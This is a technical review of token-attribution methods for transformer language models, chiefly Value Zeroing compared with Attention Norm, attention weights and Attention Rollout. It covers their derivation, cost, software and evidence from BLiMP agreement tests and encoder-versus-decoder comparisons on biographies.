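For a given target, J_i and y_i are the same for every token j, so the tokens' scores differ only because of δ_ij. The two methods will rank the tokens similarly if the layer stretches their vectors by similar factors and similar fractions of the resulting changes are perpendicular to the output, because the lengths of the vectors then determine both rankings.

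They can disagree when a token's vector runs along the existing output, as C's does. This should be less common in a real model than in two dimensions, because the cosine between two random vectors of 768 entries is typically about 0.04. But a trained model's vectors aren't random, and a token whose vector resembles the target's own may well be an exception. Normalization weights and the feed-forward block can also strengthen one token's vector more than another's, even if both have the same length. The approximation also fails for large vectors, giving 0.020 instead of 0.0286 for B.

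A test on BERT fits the prediction that Attention Norm and Value Zeroing will often agree. In *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024) scored words that reveal a person's gender in short biographies. Attention Norm gave results consistent with Value Zeroing, while raw attention weights and Attention Rollout showed no clear pattern. They had no implementation of Attention Norm for decoders, so they couldn't make the same comparison on GPT-2.

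The link also depends on how Attention Norm combines the heads. In their speech study, Mohebbi and colleagues calculate it by averaging the lengths of the heads' vectors. This average misses cancellation between heads, so the exact link holds only for Kobayashi and colleagues' layer-wise version, which adds the heads' vectors before measuring the length.

### Squared effects and split words

The square in the approximation makes Value Zeroing scores more uneven than Attention Norm scores. In the example, B's Attention Norm is 11 times A's, but its cosine distance is about 105 times A's. The order of the scores is therefore easier to interpret than their proportions. B's share of 98.8% doesn't mean that B supplied 98.8% of the new representation, or even of what attention added.

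For the same reason, the scores of several tokens don't add up to the score for removing them together. If two tokens add the same small vector, removing both roughly doubles the angle and so quadruples the distance. This matters when a word consists of several tokens. In the speech study, a word covered 19 encoder positions on average, and Mohebbi and colleagues zeroed all of a word's value vectors at once. Amirzadeh and colleagues zeroed tokens one at a time and took the highest score among a word's pieces. Taking the highest score can understate the contribution of a split word whose pieces add similar vectors.

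Removing one token at a time can also miss a joint effect entirely. Suppose the feed-forward block replaces negative numbers with zero, and for one entry the residual vector supplies 1 and two other tokens supply −2 each. The total is −3, so the result is 0. Removing either token alone raises the total to −1, which still gives 0. Removing both would give 1. Together the two tokens change the result from 1 to 0, but removing them one at a time shows no contribution from either at that entry. Blank-out has a similar weakness when two words carry the same information.

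### Deleting the token or blocking attention to it

One can remove a token by deleting it from the layer's input, or by blocking attention to it by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax, as a causal mask does for later tokens. Both methods change the attention weights on the other tokens, because those weights must still sum to 1.

In the example, blocking attention to A changes C's weights from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0, 0.75, 0.25). The output becomes (1.5, 3), at a cosine distance of 0.019 from the original. This distance is about 70 times the one from zeroing A's value vector, and not much less than the 0.026 from blocking B. Nearly all of the effect comes from the weights on B and C increasing to two and a half times their former size. Deleting A from this layer's input would have the same effect on C.

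Changing the weights would give the same result as Value Zeroing only if we set A's weight to zero after the softmax and left the others unchanged. The weights would then sum to 0.4, and the output would be (0.60, 2.4), as before.

Replacing the token, as blank-out does, also changes the attention weights. In the post *Value Zeroing*, Mohebbi illustrates this with the text "The movie is great. I really liked it." A classifier attended mostly to "great", but its confidence stayed the same when researchers replaced that word with a mask token. Mohebbi attributes this to the model's attention moving to "liked", which also signals a positive review, so the unchanged confidence doesn't mean that "great" was unimportant.

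Value Zeroing prevents this kind of compensation within the layer, so the score reflects what the token contributed under the original weights. However, the score leaves out the token's influence on those weights. For example, a separator that receives 60% of a head's attention keeps the weights on the other tokens low.

Huang and Chan (2026) make a similar distinction when they test explanation methods in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They remove input tokens and either let the model recompute its attention weights or reuse the weights from the original text. The first test includes the effects of redirected attention, while the second mainly measures the loss of the removed tokens' content.

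### From one layer to the whole model

Mohebbi's post describes the layer-wise scores for RoBERTa on the sentence "Either you win the game or you [mask] the game". In the first two layers, tokens draw mainly on their neighbours, and "either" and "or" exchange information. In layers 4 to 7, matching words in the two halves contribute to each other, such as "win" and the masked verb. In layers 9 to 11, most tokens draw on "win" and "or". In the last layer, each token has a high score only for itself, which Mohebbi interprets to mean that hardly any mixing occurs there.

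The last of these interpretations needs some care, because scores that sum to 1 don't measure how much a layer mixes in total. If removing two tokens changes the output by 0.02 and 0.01 in one layer and by 0.0002 and 0.0001 in another, their shares are two-thirds and one-third in both. Comparing the amount of mixing between layers requires the distances before normalization. A high score on the diagonal also doesn't measure what the residual connection carries, since Value Zeroing leaves that connection in place.

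*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* traces contributions back to the input tokens by multiplying the layers' score matrices, as in Attention Rollout. Contributions along different paths therefore still can't cancel each other out.

The residual connection causes another problem. C's normalized row in the example is (0.009, 0.988, 0.002), so multiplying such rows without an identity matrix treats C's new representation as 98.8% B. But removing B turned that representation by only 13.7 degrees, and most of its length comes from C's own residual vector. Averaging the rows with an identity matrix would lower B's share to 49%, but a fixed equal split is as arbitrary here as it is for attention weights. The layer-wise scores measure the effects of removing tokens, and normalizing them doesn't turn them into proportions of a mixture.

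### Which distance?

Value Zeroing avoids some assumptions that other methods make; for example, it does not need a trained classifier. Mohebbi describes it as free of underlying assumptions, but the choice of distance and the choice of zero as the replacement can both affect the ranking.

For models that normalize after each block, such as BERT, the choice of distance measure should matter relatively little. If the final normalization's weights γ were all 1 and its biases β all 0, every output would have length √d, where d is the number of entries. The squared Euclidean distance between two outputs would then be 2d times their cosine distance, so both measures would rank the tokens identically. With BERT's learned weights and biases, this holds only approximately.

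Models that normalize before each block don't normalize the layer's output, so a token can considerably change the output's length, which cosine distance ignores. Ignoring length is partly justified because the next block normalizes its input, which removes most of the effect of a change in length alone. But length also affects later layers, because adding the same update to a longer vector changes its direction less.

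A few unusually large entries in the output can dominate Euclidean distance. Cosine distance has an advantage in this case because the output points largely along those entries, so a small change in them hardly affects the angle.

The choice of distance measure can matter in principle. Ferrando and colleagues' ALTI score uses Manhattan distance, so it can give a token a higher score for lengthening a representation, a change that cosine distance ignores.

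### Zero, the average or a corrupted vector

Setting a token's value vector to zero shows what the layer would produce if the token had added nothing. Another sensible comparison is to replace the value vector with the average over the text. Suppose every token had the same value vector. The attention output would be the same however the model distributed its weights, so no token would add anything distinctive. Using the average would correctly give every token a score of zero. Zeroing would still change the output, and tokens with larger weights would tend to get higher scores.

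In the three-token example, the average of the transformed value vectors is about (0.7, 0.67). The table compares the two replacements.

| Token | Distance with zero | Distance with the average |
|---|---|---|
| A (separator) | 0.00027 | 0.0033 |
| B (content word) | 0.0286 | 0.0115 |
| C (target) | 0.00006 | 0.0005 |

The order stays the same, but A's share rises from 0.9% to 22%. A has a large weight but adds almost nothing, so replacing its vector with an average one introduces content that wasn't there. Zero is therefore the better replacement for measuring what a separator or another attention sink contributed. The average is better for finding which tokens contributed something different from the rest.

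Amirzadeh and colleagues tried a third replacement, which they call value patching. They rewrote each biography with every cue word changed to the opposite gender, so that "Ron Masak is an American actor" became "Amy Willinsky is an American actress". They ran the model on the rewritten text and saved its value vectors. Then they ran it on the original text, replaced one token's value vector in one layer with the saved one, and measured the fall in the probability of the correct pronoun:

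value patching score = p(correct pronoun | original run) − p(correct pronoun | run with one value vector replaced)

A corrupted vector keeps much of what the two versions of a word have in common, such as part of speech, and changes mainly the gender. The score is therefore more specific than one based on zeroing. But every word must have a counterpart that splits into the same number of tokens, so that positions in the two texts match. Amirzadeh and colleagues met this requirement with a list of word pairs and a few fixed names, but most words in ordinary text have no obvious opposite.

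Value patching also differs in that it measures the effect on the model's prediction. Attention weights stay fixed in the layer where the vector is replaced, but later layers compute theirs from the changed vectors. If value patching and Value Zeroing give different results for a word, the reason could be what each method replaces the value vector with or where it measures the effect.

### Cost

Value Zeroing is much slower than the other three scores because it recomputes every layer once for each token. A text of n tokens therefore requires roughly the work of n additional runs of the model. For 512 tokens in the 12-layer BERT-base, that means 6,144 layer computations in addition to the usual 12.

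Zeroing a value vector only subtracts δ_ij from a known sum, so one can reuse the attention weights and value vectors from the first run. But the normalization and feed-forward steps must run again for every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of the text quadruples this work. In a decoder with 32 layers and a prompt of 10,000 tokens, an ordinary run applies the feed-forward block 320,000 times, while scoring every pair that the causal mask allows would take about 1.6 billion applications. Scoring a single target in a single layer needs only one application per token, so the method remains practical for long texts when one needs scores for only a few targets and layers.

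Huang and Chan measured how long each method took to explain a film review with Llama 3.1 8B. Reading the attention weights took 0.31 seconds, a simple gradient method 0.63, integrated gradients 6.45 and Value Zeroing 45.2. With Mistral 7B, Value Zeroing took 47.8 seconds. Huang and Chan attribute Value Zeroing's slowness to the many runs it requires, though these times are for one implementation. When they tested how well the scores matched the models' behaviour, the results for Value Zeroing were mixed.

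### Software

Inseq, a Python library for explaining the output of text-generating models, includes an implementation of Value Zeroing. It supports decoders and encoder-decoder models, and it can return separate scores for each layer or combine them. It uses cosine distance by default, with Euclidean distance as an option. Inseq normally zeroes value vectors in all heads, but users can choose particular heads in particular layers to test one head's contribution. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2024) stated in *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* that no other toolkit offered Value Zeroing at the time. Inseq can also load models in 4-bit or 8-bit precision to reduce memory use.

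Mohebbi and colleagues have published their code for encoders and for speech models. Readers new to the method can try van Beers's online demo, *Value Zeroing*, which shows scores with and without rollout.

The standard Value Zeroing score compares two outputs of a layer. According to Inseq's code, the method doesn't rely on the predicted output at all, so the scores for a given position are the same whichever next word one wants to explain. Inseq presents it alongside methods that do explain predictions, which can cause confusion. Huang and Chan, for instance, write that Value Zeroing directly measures the effect of zeroing on the model's prediction, and that it should therefore in theory set the upper limit in tests that delete tokens and track the predicted probability.

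## Which score best finds the words that matter in an encoder?

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, the 2023 paper that introduced Value Zeroing, has the fullest comparison of the scores in encoders. Value Zeroing came first in all three of its tests, Attention Norm did moderately well, Attention Rollout did badly, and raw attention weights were at best slightly better than random numbers and sometimes worse. The authors were testing their own method, although one of them, Zuidema, had also co-invented Attention Rollout.

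### Sentences with a known cue word

The test sentences come from BLiMP, a collection of pairs of nearly identical English sentences, one grammatical and the other not. The researchers took 4,276 examples of number agreement from five BLiMP datasets and replaced the word that has to agree with a mask token. In "Jeffrey has not passed [mask] museums", the model must choose between "these" and "this", and the cue word is "museums". In "The pictures of Martha [mask] not disgust Anne", the choice is between "do" and "does", and the cue word is "pictures". Other sentences test pronouns such as "themselves". A parser located the cue words.

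The main experiments used pre-trained BERT-base, both before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. The researchers fine-tuned the model on half of the sentences to choose between the right and the wrong word, and ran all the tests on the other half. BERT chose correctly 96% of the time before fine-tuning and 99% after. For every method, the researchers scaled all the tokens' scores for the mask's representation to sum to 1.

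### Does the score pick out the cue word?

The simplest test, cue alignment, checks in each layer whether the cue word gets a high score. The researchers measured this in two ways. The dot product is the cue word's share of the total score:

dot product = Σ_j s_j ξ_j

where s_j is token j's score and ξ_j is 1 for tokens of the cue word and 0 for all others. Average precision uses only the ranking. If the cue word is a single token in rank r, its average precision is 1/r, so it is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.33 for third.

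Suppose that the content word B were the cue word in the three-token example from the first section:

| Score | Dot product | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Attention Norm | 0.81 | 1 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.99 | 1 |

Attention Norm and Value Zeroing both rank B first, but Value Zeroing has the higher dot product because its scores grow roughly with the square of a token's effect. The dot product therefore somewhat favours Value Zeroing even when the rankings are the same, a bias that average precision doesn't have.

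In BERT, Value Zeroing gave the cue word higher scores than the other context-mixing methods across all layers, by both measures. Raw attention weights did worse than random scores. In a sentence of 11 tokens, random scores give a one-token cue word an average share of 9%, so BERT typically gave the cue word less than an even share of its attention. Attention Norm did much better than raw attention, which fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that the tokens that receive the most attention tend to have short value vectors.

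The extended version of Attention Norm, which includes the residual connection and the first normalization, did poorly, but this doesn't on its own show that it is less accurate. It includes the mask's large residual vector in the mask's own score, so the cue word can usually rank second at best, while Value Zeroing doesn't score the residual vector at all. Leaving the mask out of every ranking would make the comparison fairer. GlobEnc and ALTI also did poorly, but the researchers used them here without rollout, and both were designed to have their scores combined across layers.

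RoBERTa and ELECTRA, a similar encoder, gave the same result as BERT. The result also held under a measure that counts how many other tokens one has to check before reaching the cue word. Replacing cosine distance with Euclidean distance or a rank correlation did not noticeably change the pattern for Value Zeroing in BERT, as one would expect in a model that normalizes each layer's output.

### What cue alignment assumes

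Cue alignment treats a higher score for the cue word as better in every layer. The model must use the cue word somewhere, since its answer is nearly always right and nothing else in the sentence reliably determines that answer. But it doesn't have to use the word directly or in every layer. In "Sara noticed [mask] white hospitals", the vector at "white" could pick up the plural from the cue word, "hospitals", in one layer and pass it to the mask in the next. A faithful score for that next layer would then be high for "white". A score that gave 100% to the cue word in every layer would pass this test perfectly but clearly be wrong.

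*NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2024) repeated the test on RoBERTa with the same five BLiMP datasets, and its results show that a score can do well on it without measuring context mixing. To compute the score, the model's output layer is applied to the vector at each token to measure how strongly that vector points to the correct word, and the result is multiplied by the length of the token's input vector. In almost all layers of the fine-tuned model, these scores had a higher dot product with the cue word than those from Value Zeroing, GlobEnc or ALTI.

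More surprisingly, Abbasi and colleagues got a dot product of 0.14 and an average precision of 0.35 using only the length of the input vector, which doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence. The best method was also surprising. It measured how strongly each token's vector pointed to the word "plural", and reached 0.28 and 0.50 in layer 7. This identifies tokens whose vectors contain information about number, whether or not they contributed to the mask's representation, so high cue alignment is not enough to show that a score measures contributions. They didn't test raw attention or Attention Norm, so the ranking of those two still depends on the original study.

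A control experiment in Mohebbi and colleagues' speech study tested whether high scores come from the network's design or the positions of the words. The task was to transcribe French words that sound the same in the singular and the plural. In "Elle a perdu les livres" ("She lost the books"), only "les" reveals that the last word is "livres" and not "livre". The researchers selected 1,000 recordings that all their models had transcribed correctly. In XLSR-53, a speech encoder with 24 layers, the cue word's scores were low and uniform when the model had random weights. They were clearly higher in the trained model's middle layers, especially layers 10, 12 and 15, so the high scores reflect something the model learned. This was not an independent replication, because the same four people wrote both studies.

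### Comparing the layers with a probe

If a layer gives the mask information about number, the number should be easier to read from the mask's vector. The second test checks this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property, in this case singular or plural, from a model's representations without changing the model.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure for a probe, because a probe with enough training may succeed even when the information is hard to extract. The researchers therefore used description length, the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the vectors. According to *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021), this length reflects the effort needed to reach a given accuracy, in either probe complexity or amount of data.

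They calculated it with the online code from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020):

1. The sender transmits the first block of labels without a probe, at a cost of log₂ K bits per label. K is the number of classes, so with two classes each label costs one bit.
2. Sender and receiver both train the same probe on that block.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9 and 1 bit for 0.5.
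4. Both train a new probe on all the labels sent so far, and continue until no labels are left.

A probe that learns from few examples uses fewer bits early on, so the total also reflects how quickly it learns. The other common way to estimate description length counts the bits needed to send both the probe and the labels. It often gives much looser estimates, according to *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

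For N labels, the result of the test is

compression = N log₂ K / description length

Random guessing gives a compression of 1. If 1,000 labels take 100 bits for the first 100 and an average of 0.3 bits for each of the rest, the total is 370 bits and the compression is 2.7. In the fine-tuned BERT, compression jumped from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9. Value Zeroing's cue alignment was also higher in these two layers.

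The researchers then calculated the rank correlation, across layers, between compression and the cue word's share of each score.

| Score | Pre-trained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Attention weights | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Attention Norm | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Attention Norm with the residual connection | −0.35 | −0.24 |
| The same with the first normalization | 0.12 | 0.17 |
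| GlobEnc, without rollout | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| ALTI, without rollout | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| Gradient times input | −0.96 | −0.99 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.86 | −0.77 |
| DeepLIFT (a method related to gradients) | −0.97 | −1.00 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Value Zeroing has the highest correlation, but BERT-base has only 12 layers, so each correlation is calculated from 12 points. A rank correlation on 12 points has to reach about 0.59 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Value Zeroing (0.65) just passes this threshold and Attention Norm (0.52) just misses it. The difference between them could easily be due to chance, and the evidence is even weaker because neighbouring layers aren't independent of each other.

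The test also compares mismatched quantities. Compression depends on everything the mask's vector has accumulated up to a given layer, while a layer-wise score covers only what the mask took in during that layer. Suppose the mask got the number from the cue word only in layer 4, and compression rose slightly in each layer. A perfectly accurate score would be high only in layer 4, and its correlation with compression would be about −0.2. Comparing the scores with the increase in compression at each layer would be more appropriate. The jumps at layers 4 and 9 are evidence of this kind, but there are only two.

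Compression rises steadily through the layers, so the correlation mainly shows whether a score's cue alignment also rises with depth. For gradient methods the correlation is strongly negative because their cue alignment falls with depth. These methods measure how much the prediction depends on the vector at each position, rather than context mixing. The prediction uses only the mask's final vector, so once the mask has taken in the number, the vector at the cue word hardly matters. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* concludes that gradient methods are unreliable for studying single layers, but a correct gradient score should show this decline.

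### Comparing the combined scores with blank-out

The third test measures how well the scores identify the words that BERT's decision depends on. The researchers calculated each token's blank-out score with BERT choosing only between the correct word and its wrong alternative. They used rollout to combine the layer-wise scores, then compared the resulting token rankings with the blank-out ranking. DeepLIFT doesn't need rollout because it scores the input tokens directly. The table shows the rank correlations.

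| Score | Pre-trained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Attention weights (Attention Rollout) | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Attention Norm | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Attention Norm with the residual connection | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| The same with the first normalization | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

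Value Zeroing again has the highest correlation, but 0.31 is low. One reason is that a single cue word determines the answer in these sentences. Blanking out any other word should change little, so the order of the other words in the blank-out ranking is largely noise, but it still affects the correlation. If a score always ranked the cue word first and the others at random, its average correlation in a sentence of n tokens would be 3/(n + 1), or 0.25 for 11 tokens. Value Zeroing's results are about what such a score would get. A score could also reach 0.25 in other ways, so the correlation doesn't prove that Value Zeroing ranks words like this.

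In the example "The pictures of some hat [mask] scaring Marcus", Value Zeroing and blank-out both gave "pictures" great importance. Gradient methods tended to highlight "hat", the misleading singular noun, and attention-based scores concentrated on the opening marker.

Blank-out is itself an imperfect reference. The unknown-word token it inserts is rare in ordinary BERT input, because the tokenizer splits most rare words into smaller pieces, so BERT may respond to it atypically. Blank-out and Value Zeroing also both remove one token at a time, so blank-out's rankings may agree more with Value Zeroing's than with those of other methods.

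### Why Attention Rollout had done well before

Attention Rollout's correlation of −0.10 is far below the 0.71 that Abnar and Zuidema found in the last layer of their small encoder, also using blank-out on number agreement. No experiment has isolated the cause, but differences between the two models probably contribute.

Abnar and Zuidema trained their model from scratch only to predict verb number. Its raw attention in the first layer already agreed well with blank-out, so rollout had good weights to start from. BERT learned to fill in all kinds of missing words, and it attends heavily to separators and the opening marker, which distorts rollout's scores.

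Fine-tuning BERT on agreement raised the correlation only to −0.07, so the choice of task can't be the main explanation. BERT probably still attends to special tokens after fine-tuning. In the "pictures" example, the opening marker got high attention-based scores even though it had no role in the fine-tuning task. Rollout had already done badly on DistilBERT, another pre-trained model, although that test used a sentiment task and compared the scores with gradients.

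Depth may also contribute, because BERT has twice as many layers as the small encoder and the errors from rollout's fixed half-and-half rule build up with each layer. In addition, Abnar and Zuidema used scores for the classification token, while the BLiMP test used scores for a mask token in the middle of a sentence.

### Tests by other researchers

Two other groups have reported poor results for Value Zeroing when its scores are combined across layers. It did poorly on DecompX's masking test, which Modarressi and colleagues ran on RoBERTa using film reviews and inference between sentences. Abbasi and colleagues found that it was not faithful on film reviews. Both groups were proposing rival methods, and Pilehvar was a member of both.

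Both partly blame rollout. Modarressi and colleagues also object that blank-out can miss words that carry the same information as each other, such as "great" and "amusing" in "The movie was great and amusing". Abbasi and colleagues make the same criticism of Value Zeroing.

This objection is much stronger for film reviews than for BLiMP, where the researchers chose sentences with a single decisive word. The conflicting results may therefore both be right, because Value Zeroing combined with rollout may find a single cue word fairly well but do badly when the evidence is spread over several words. Modarressi and colleagues mention that the different set-ups could have contributed to the conflict, since the model fills in a word in BLiMP but classifies a text in their own tasks.

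On classification tasks, the evidence favours methods that split the vectors. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024), DecompX and ALTI did best of several methods on two tests: whether the highest-scoring tokens were enough to preserve a classifier's prediction, and whether removing them changed it.

The finding that Value Zeroing and Attention Norm are better than raw attention within a single layer has held up better, but its support comes largely from people connected with the original study. The biography experiments by Amirzadeh and colleagues support it for BERT, and two of those three researchers also worked on the 2023 paper. Some later studies take the finding as established. For example, the speech translation study *Listening or Reading?* (2025) uses Value Zeroing because it is "more reliable than directly inspecting attention weights".

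By contrast, raw attention did well in one independent test, though on encoder-decoder models. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) calculated scores between source and target words in two translation models, Marian-MT and mBART. They then fed these scores into the attention of a smaller, untrained model and measured how much its translations from German, French and Arabic into English improved. Raw attention, Value Zeroing and a method that multiplies a layer's activations by their gradients consistently improved the translations most. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the other gradient methods helped less.

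Raw attention can succeed here despite failing on BLiMP because translation depends on matching source words with target words, which attention weights do reasonably well. The BLiMP test concerns attention within one sentence, where special tokens receive much of the weight. The translation test also probably favours scores that resemble attention, because the smaller model receives them through its attention mechanism. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another transformer to reproduce each method's scores, attention was the easiest to reproduce. The more accurately this transformer reproduced a method's three highest scores for each target word, the more that method helped the smaller model. A score can therefore help train another model without being the most faithful account of the model it came from.

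## Do the scores agree when encoders are compared with decoders?

The BLiMP tests used encoders and sentences with a single cue word. Most current language models are decoders, and ordinary text often gives the same information several times. Amirzadeh and colleagues compared BERT with GPT-2 on texts with up to six cue words. In BERT, Value Zeroing and Attention Norm both gave the first cues the highest scores. In GPT-2, Value Zeroing gave the last cues the highest scores, while raw attention and Attention Rollout gave most of the weight to a single cue, almost certainly the first.

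### Biographies with several cue words

The texts come from WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies, and the model must predict the last gendered pronoun. One text introduces Ron Masak as an American actor. Its second sentence starts with "He" and ends with "much of his work is in theater". The target is "his", and the cues are "Ron", "Masak", "actor" and "He". BERT received the whole text with a mask token in place of "his", while GPT-2 received only the part up to "much of".

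Amirzadeh and colleagues counted the person's first and last names as the first two cues and found the others with a list of gendered words, such as "actress", "he" and "father". They sorted the texts by number of cues, from two to six, and kept 287 test texts for each number, or 1,435 in all. They fine-tuned both models on another 2,525 texts to choose the right pronoun.

The study's assumption that any one of the cues settles the answer isn't quite true, since a surname seldom reveals a person's gender. A word list also doesn't show whom a word refers to, and "father" in a biography may well mean the subject's father.

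| Accuracy on the test texts | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 86.6% | 66.7% |
| After fine-tuning | 97.8% | 77.9% |

Amirzadeh and colleagues attribute GPT-2's lower accuracy mainly to its inability to see the text after the target. Some of its errors may be unrelated to gender, because "much of" could just as well continue with "the".

For each model, they analysed only the texts it had answered correctly. At these accuracies, that leaves about 1,400 texts for the fine-tuned BERT and about 960 for the pre-trained GPT-2, so the two models' averages come from partly different texts.

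### First cues in BERT, last cues in GPT-2

According to Value Zeroing, the first two cues contributed most to the target's representation in pre-trained BERT, starting in the middle layers. After fine-tuning, the first cue dominated. In GPT-2, the later cues contributed more from the early layers onwards, and their contribution peaked near the top of the network. The first cue contributed least. Fine-tuning increased the last cue's lead.

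The preferences were much less extreme in texts with many cues. In the fine-tuned BERT, the highest average score of any cue in any layer was 0.80 with two cues but 0.29 with six. In the fine-tuned GPT-2, the highest score with six cues was 0.21. Part of this drop occurs because each layer's scores sum to 1, so a longer text divides that total among more tokens.

Individual texts can also differ from the average. For example, a biography of the singer Leibu Levin mentions "his own work" and "his last years", and then requires the pronoun "he". In its final layers, BERT drew mainly on the first name, as expected. GPT-2 drew on the second "his", but also on the first name.

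BERT might have favored names rather than the first position. To check this, Amirzadeh and colleagues removed the surname and replaced the first name with "he" or "she". The pattern stayed the same in both models.

This control also rules out a possible artefact. The study gave each word the highest score among its tokens, which favours words made of several tokens, as names often are. "He" and "she" are single tokens, so they don't have this advantage.

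However, the first cue in a Wikipedia biography is usually also the subject of the opening sentence and names the person the text is about. The control doesn't separate these roles from position, so BERT might rely on the cue that names the main character rather than on the earliest cue.

### The other scores

The paper's appendix plots all four scores for BERT and three for GPT-2. The table gives the highest average score that any cue reached in any layer, for texts with two cues.

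| Score | BERT, pre-trained | BERT, fine-tuned | GPT-2, pre-trained | GPT-2, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attention Rollout | below 0.05 | below 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Attention Norm | 0.20 | 0.38 | not tested | not tested |
| Value Zeroing | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

In BERT, Attention Norm and Value Zeroing gave higher scores to the same cues. Value Zeroing's higher peaks don't necessarily indicate a stronger effect, because its squared scale exaggerates differences between tokens.

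Amirzadeh and colleagues write that raw attention and Attention Rollout show a random pattern. This describes BERT reasonably well, since neither score singled out any cue for long, but it doesn't fit GPT-2. In GPT-2, one cue received up to 74% of the attention, and one cue's share of the rollout score rose layer by layer to 98%. The cue is almost certainly the first name, which usually opens the text, and decoders tend to use the first token as an attention sink. With six cues, one still received up to 63% of the pre-trained GPT-2's attention.

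In GPT-2, raw attention and rollout consistently favour the cue that Value Zeroing ranks lowest. A researcher with only the attention weights would probably conclude that GPT-2, like BERT, builds the pronoun's representation from the first cue.

The evidence on rollout is limited because most of the rollout plots for GPT-2 with three or more cues contain exactly the same numbers as the raw attention plots, evidently by mistake. The plots that appear to be correct show the same steep rise, to 0.97 with three cues and 0.96 with four in the fine-tuned model. Abnar and Zuidema had warned that the causal mask would make rollout favour the earliest tokens in decoders.

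### Attention Norm in a decoder

The gap in the table has a practical cause. Amirzadeh and colleagues state that no implementation of Attention Norm existed for decoders. The formula itself needs only a small change. GPT-2 normalizes each token's vector before attention, so token j's score for target i is

‖Σ_h α^h_ij f^h(LN(x_j))‖

Normalization works on each vector separately before attention mixes them, so the attention output is still an exact sum of one vector per token, plus the output bias.

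The residual connection is easier to include in pre-norm decoders than in BERT. The attention block's output is x_i plus the attention sum, and no normalization follows until the next block, so we can split the output by token without dividing by the standard deviation of the whole sum. However, the lengths of the resulting vectors are harder to compare between layers, because the running sum tends to grow with depth.

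Oh and Schuler (2022) had already adapted the method to a decoder, GPT-2, in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, and published their code. To predict how long people take to read each word, they used the top layer of the smallest GPT-2 to calculate how widely the attention at each word spreads over the preceding words and how much it shifts from one word to the next.

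These measures improved predictions of reading times for 181 people who read stories word by word and for 10 people whose eye movements were recorded. The predictions improved further when Oh and Schuler multiplied the attention weights by the lengths of the transformed value vectors. They expected this because a special token such as GPT-2's end-of-text marker can receive heavy attention even though its value vector has almost zero length. Their results show that Attention Norm is practical in GPT-2, but a better match with human reading times isn't evidence that a score is faithful to the model.

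In their study of feed-forward blocks, Kobayashi and colleagues also computed norm-based scores for GPT-2 and for OPT, another decoder. They say their code is public, but the project's page, *Implementations for 3 papers introducing to analyze Transformers using vector norms*, describes it as coming soon and links to the code for the two earlier papers on BERT-type models. Oh and Schuler's code would be enough to start from, but it scores each head separately and would need a step that adds the heads' vectors.

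Attention Norm would probably agree with Value Zeroing in GPT-2. If the first name receives 74% of a head's attention but has a transformed value vector of length 0.1, its score is 0.074. A late pronoun with 5% of the attention and a vector of length 2 would score 0.1. These lengths are invented, and a first name might have a longer vector than an end-of-text marker, so the prediction needs testing.

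### Value patching: does the pronoun depend on the same cues?

A cue can change the target's representation without affecting the choice between "he" and "she". Amirzadeh and colleagues therefore also used value patching, in which they replaced a cue's value vector with one from a gender-reversed version of the text and measured how far the probability of the correct pronoun fell. The results support the contrast they saw with Value Zeroing. Patching the first cue lowered the probability most in the fine-tuned BERT, while patching later cues usually lowered it more in the fine-tuned GPT-2.

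The exception was GPT-2 with two cues, where patching the first had more effect than patching the second. Both cues are names, and the second is a surname, which would help GPT-2 only if it had learned in training who the person was. Amirzadeh and colleagues mention no such exception for Value Zeroing. The two results are compatible, since a surname could contribute a lot to the representation and still do little to help the model choose a pronoun.

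Even when patching a cue has an effect, the information may come from an earlier word. In the reversed version of the Ron Masak text, for example, the surname "Willinsky" follows "Amy". From the second layer on, the vector at "Willinsky" can already contain information from "Amy", and patching it would transfer that information too. Similarly, the vector at a late "he" in GPT-2 can contain information from every earlier cue. A large effect at the last cue shows that the model uses gender information at that position, but some of that information may have come from the first name.

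Most of the effects were small. In the fine-tuned BERT, the largest average fall in probability was roughly 0.15 with two cues, 0.015 with four and 0.006 with six. With six cues, the ranking of the cues in BERT therefore depends on differences of less than one percentage point. The effects were small partly because the remaining cues still point to the right answer, as does the patched cue in all the other layers.

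Value patching is also not fully independent of Value Zeroing. Both change one value vector at a time and keep the attention weights in that layer fixed, so neither measures a cue's influence on those weights. Both can also underestimate cues that duplicate each other. Their agreement would be more convincing if blank-out, which replaces the word in the input, gave the same result.

### Is the type of model responsible?

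Amirzadeh and colleagues present the contrast as one between encoders and decoders, but they tested only one of each. Those two models, BERT and GPT-2, also differ in training data and training task. Isolating the effect of the causal mask would require two models trained on the same text, one with the mask and one without.

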